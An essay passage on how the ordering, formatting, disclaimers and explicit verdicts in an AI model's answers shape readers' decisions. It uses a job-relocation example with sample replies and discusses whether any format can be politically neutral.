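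> I don't know what matters most to you, so the order here isn't a ranking. If you care most about pay and career, moving looks better, because the new job pays more and offers a better chance of promotion, and the move is a one-time cost of about a month's pay. If you care most about being near people you love, it would help to compare how often you see your parents, who live near your present home, with how often you would see your close friend in the new city. Your present job is secure, so if you care most about security, it would help to find out how secure the new one is before you decide.

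The biggest change is that the paragraphs are organized by the reader's possible priorities instead of by the two options, so there are no longer two columns of three points each to count. The moving cost is next to the pay, which makes its size easier to judge. The parents and the friend are in the same sentence because they are reasons of the same kind. In the last paragraph, the reader sees that the new job's security is still unknown.

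This version isn't perfectly neutral, because its three paragraphs suggest that three things are worth caring about and leave out others, such as living by the sea. It also adds claims that aren't in the columns, such as that the moving cost comes only once, so the two versions differ in content as well as format.

Now suppose the person has said that they have lunch with their parents every Sunday, that it's the best part of their week and that they don't need more money. They ask what the assistant would do. It could answer:

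> I'd stay. You said that Sunday lunch with your parents is the best part of your week and that you don't need more money, and I think that outweighs the rest. Your current job is also secure, and moving would cost you a month's pay.
>
> The best reason to go is the better chance of promotion. If you expect to be bored in your current job a year from now, I'd change my advice. The new job also pays more, and a close friend lives in the new city.

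Here the assistant puts the side it favours first, so a reader who takes the order as a sign of preference will be right. The assistant bases its verdict on what the person said they valued, and they can correct it if the assistant has misunderstood. The answer still includes all the reasons to go, and its second paragraph names something that would reverse the advice. Nothing is in bold, because the first two words already make the verdict clear.

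### Whether any format can be neutral

Some people would object that choosing a format carefully is futile, because no format is neutral. Something has to come first, and somebody has to decide what counts as a side. Declining to answer doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that AI can't be perfectly neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality would be and because biases enter through a model's training data, algorithms and conversations with users. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so an assistant can still come closer to it.

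"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, four of which apply to individual answers. The assistant can refuse to answer, avoid the political part of a question, present a range of reasonable views, or disclose the bias in its answer. Each has a drawback. For example, a refusal is useless to someone who needs information, and a range of views can create false balance if it includes unreasonable ones.

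The reply seems right, and it applies even better to layout than to politics in general, because the effects of layout can be measured. Suppose, using invented figures, that after reading one version of an answer, 30% of readers think the assistant favours moving and 5% think it favours staying, while for another version the figures are 12% and 10%. Neither version is perfectly neutral, but the second is plainly better if the assistant means to express no preference.

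A test like this doesn't answer every version of the objection, though. It can show that readers see no preference for moving or staying, but not whether those were the right options to compare. The person might do better to ask to do the new job from home, and an answer that treats moving and staying fairly can still mislead by leaving that option out.

### What the remedies cost

The remedies make answers longer. The six considerations about the job take 41 words as bare sentences and 108 when organised by priorities. The extra length is justified for a decision about where to live, but not for choosing between two films. The longer answer could also look more thorough than it is, since people tend to think long answers cover more viewpoints.

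A disclaimer such as "The order isn't a ranking" may help once, but a user who sees it under every list will stop reading it. It would also be false whenever the assistant had put the most important point first. Developers have been trying to cut this kind of text. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats.

The evidence that disclaimers work is mixed. Warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting their views, and telling people that a computer had picked a phrase at random didn't weaken the phrase's effect. Warnings about false balance did help in one set of experiments. An assistant should probably use disclaimers only when readers are likely to draw the wrong conclusion, such as when it gives two sides equal columns but thinks one is stronger and isn't going to say so.

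Explicit verdicts are short and clear, but they can persuade people who would otherwise have worked out their own answer. An assistant that tells millions of people how to vote has a much larger effect than a friend who gives one person the same advice. That is a good reason for companies to keep their assistants from taking sides in elections. The reason is weaker for a question about one person's job, because the answer depends on that person's circumstances. Even there, an assistant that often says "I'd stay" with little evidence could do more harm than one whose lists slightly favor one option.

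Random order is the easiest remedy. If the app flipped a coin to decide which side comes first, neither side would have an advantage in the long run. But this wouldn't make any one reader's decision less dependent on the layout. Suppose that 520 of every 1,000 readers choose to move when they see moving first, and 480 choose to move when they see staying first. With random order, an average of 500 would choose to move, but at least 40 of every 1,000 readers would still have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

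Randomising the order can also break a natural sequence. An answer that compares a familiar mortgage with an unfamiliar one should explain the familiar one first, and a reply to an argument makes no sense before the argument itself. The assistant could randomise the order of the sides but keep the order within each side, which would work for the job example. It wouldn't work for a reader who can either sign a new lease by Friday or appeal against the rent increase by Wednesday, because the option with the earlier deadline should always come first.
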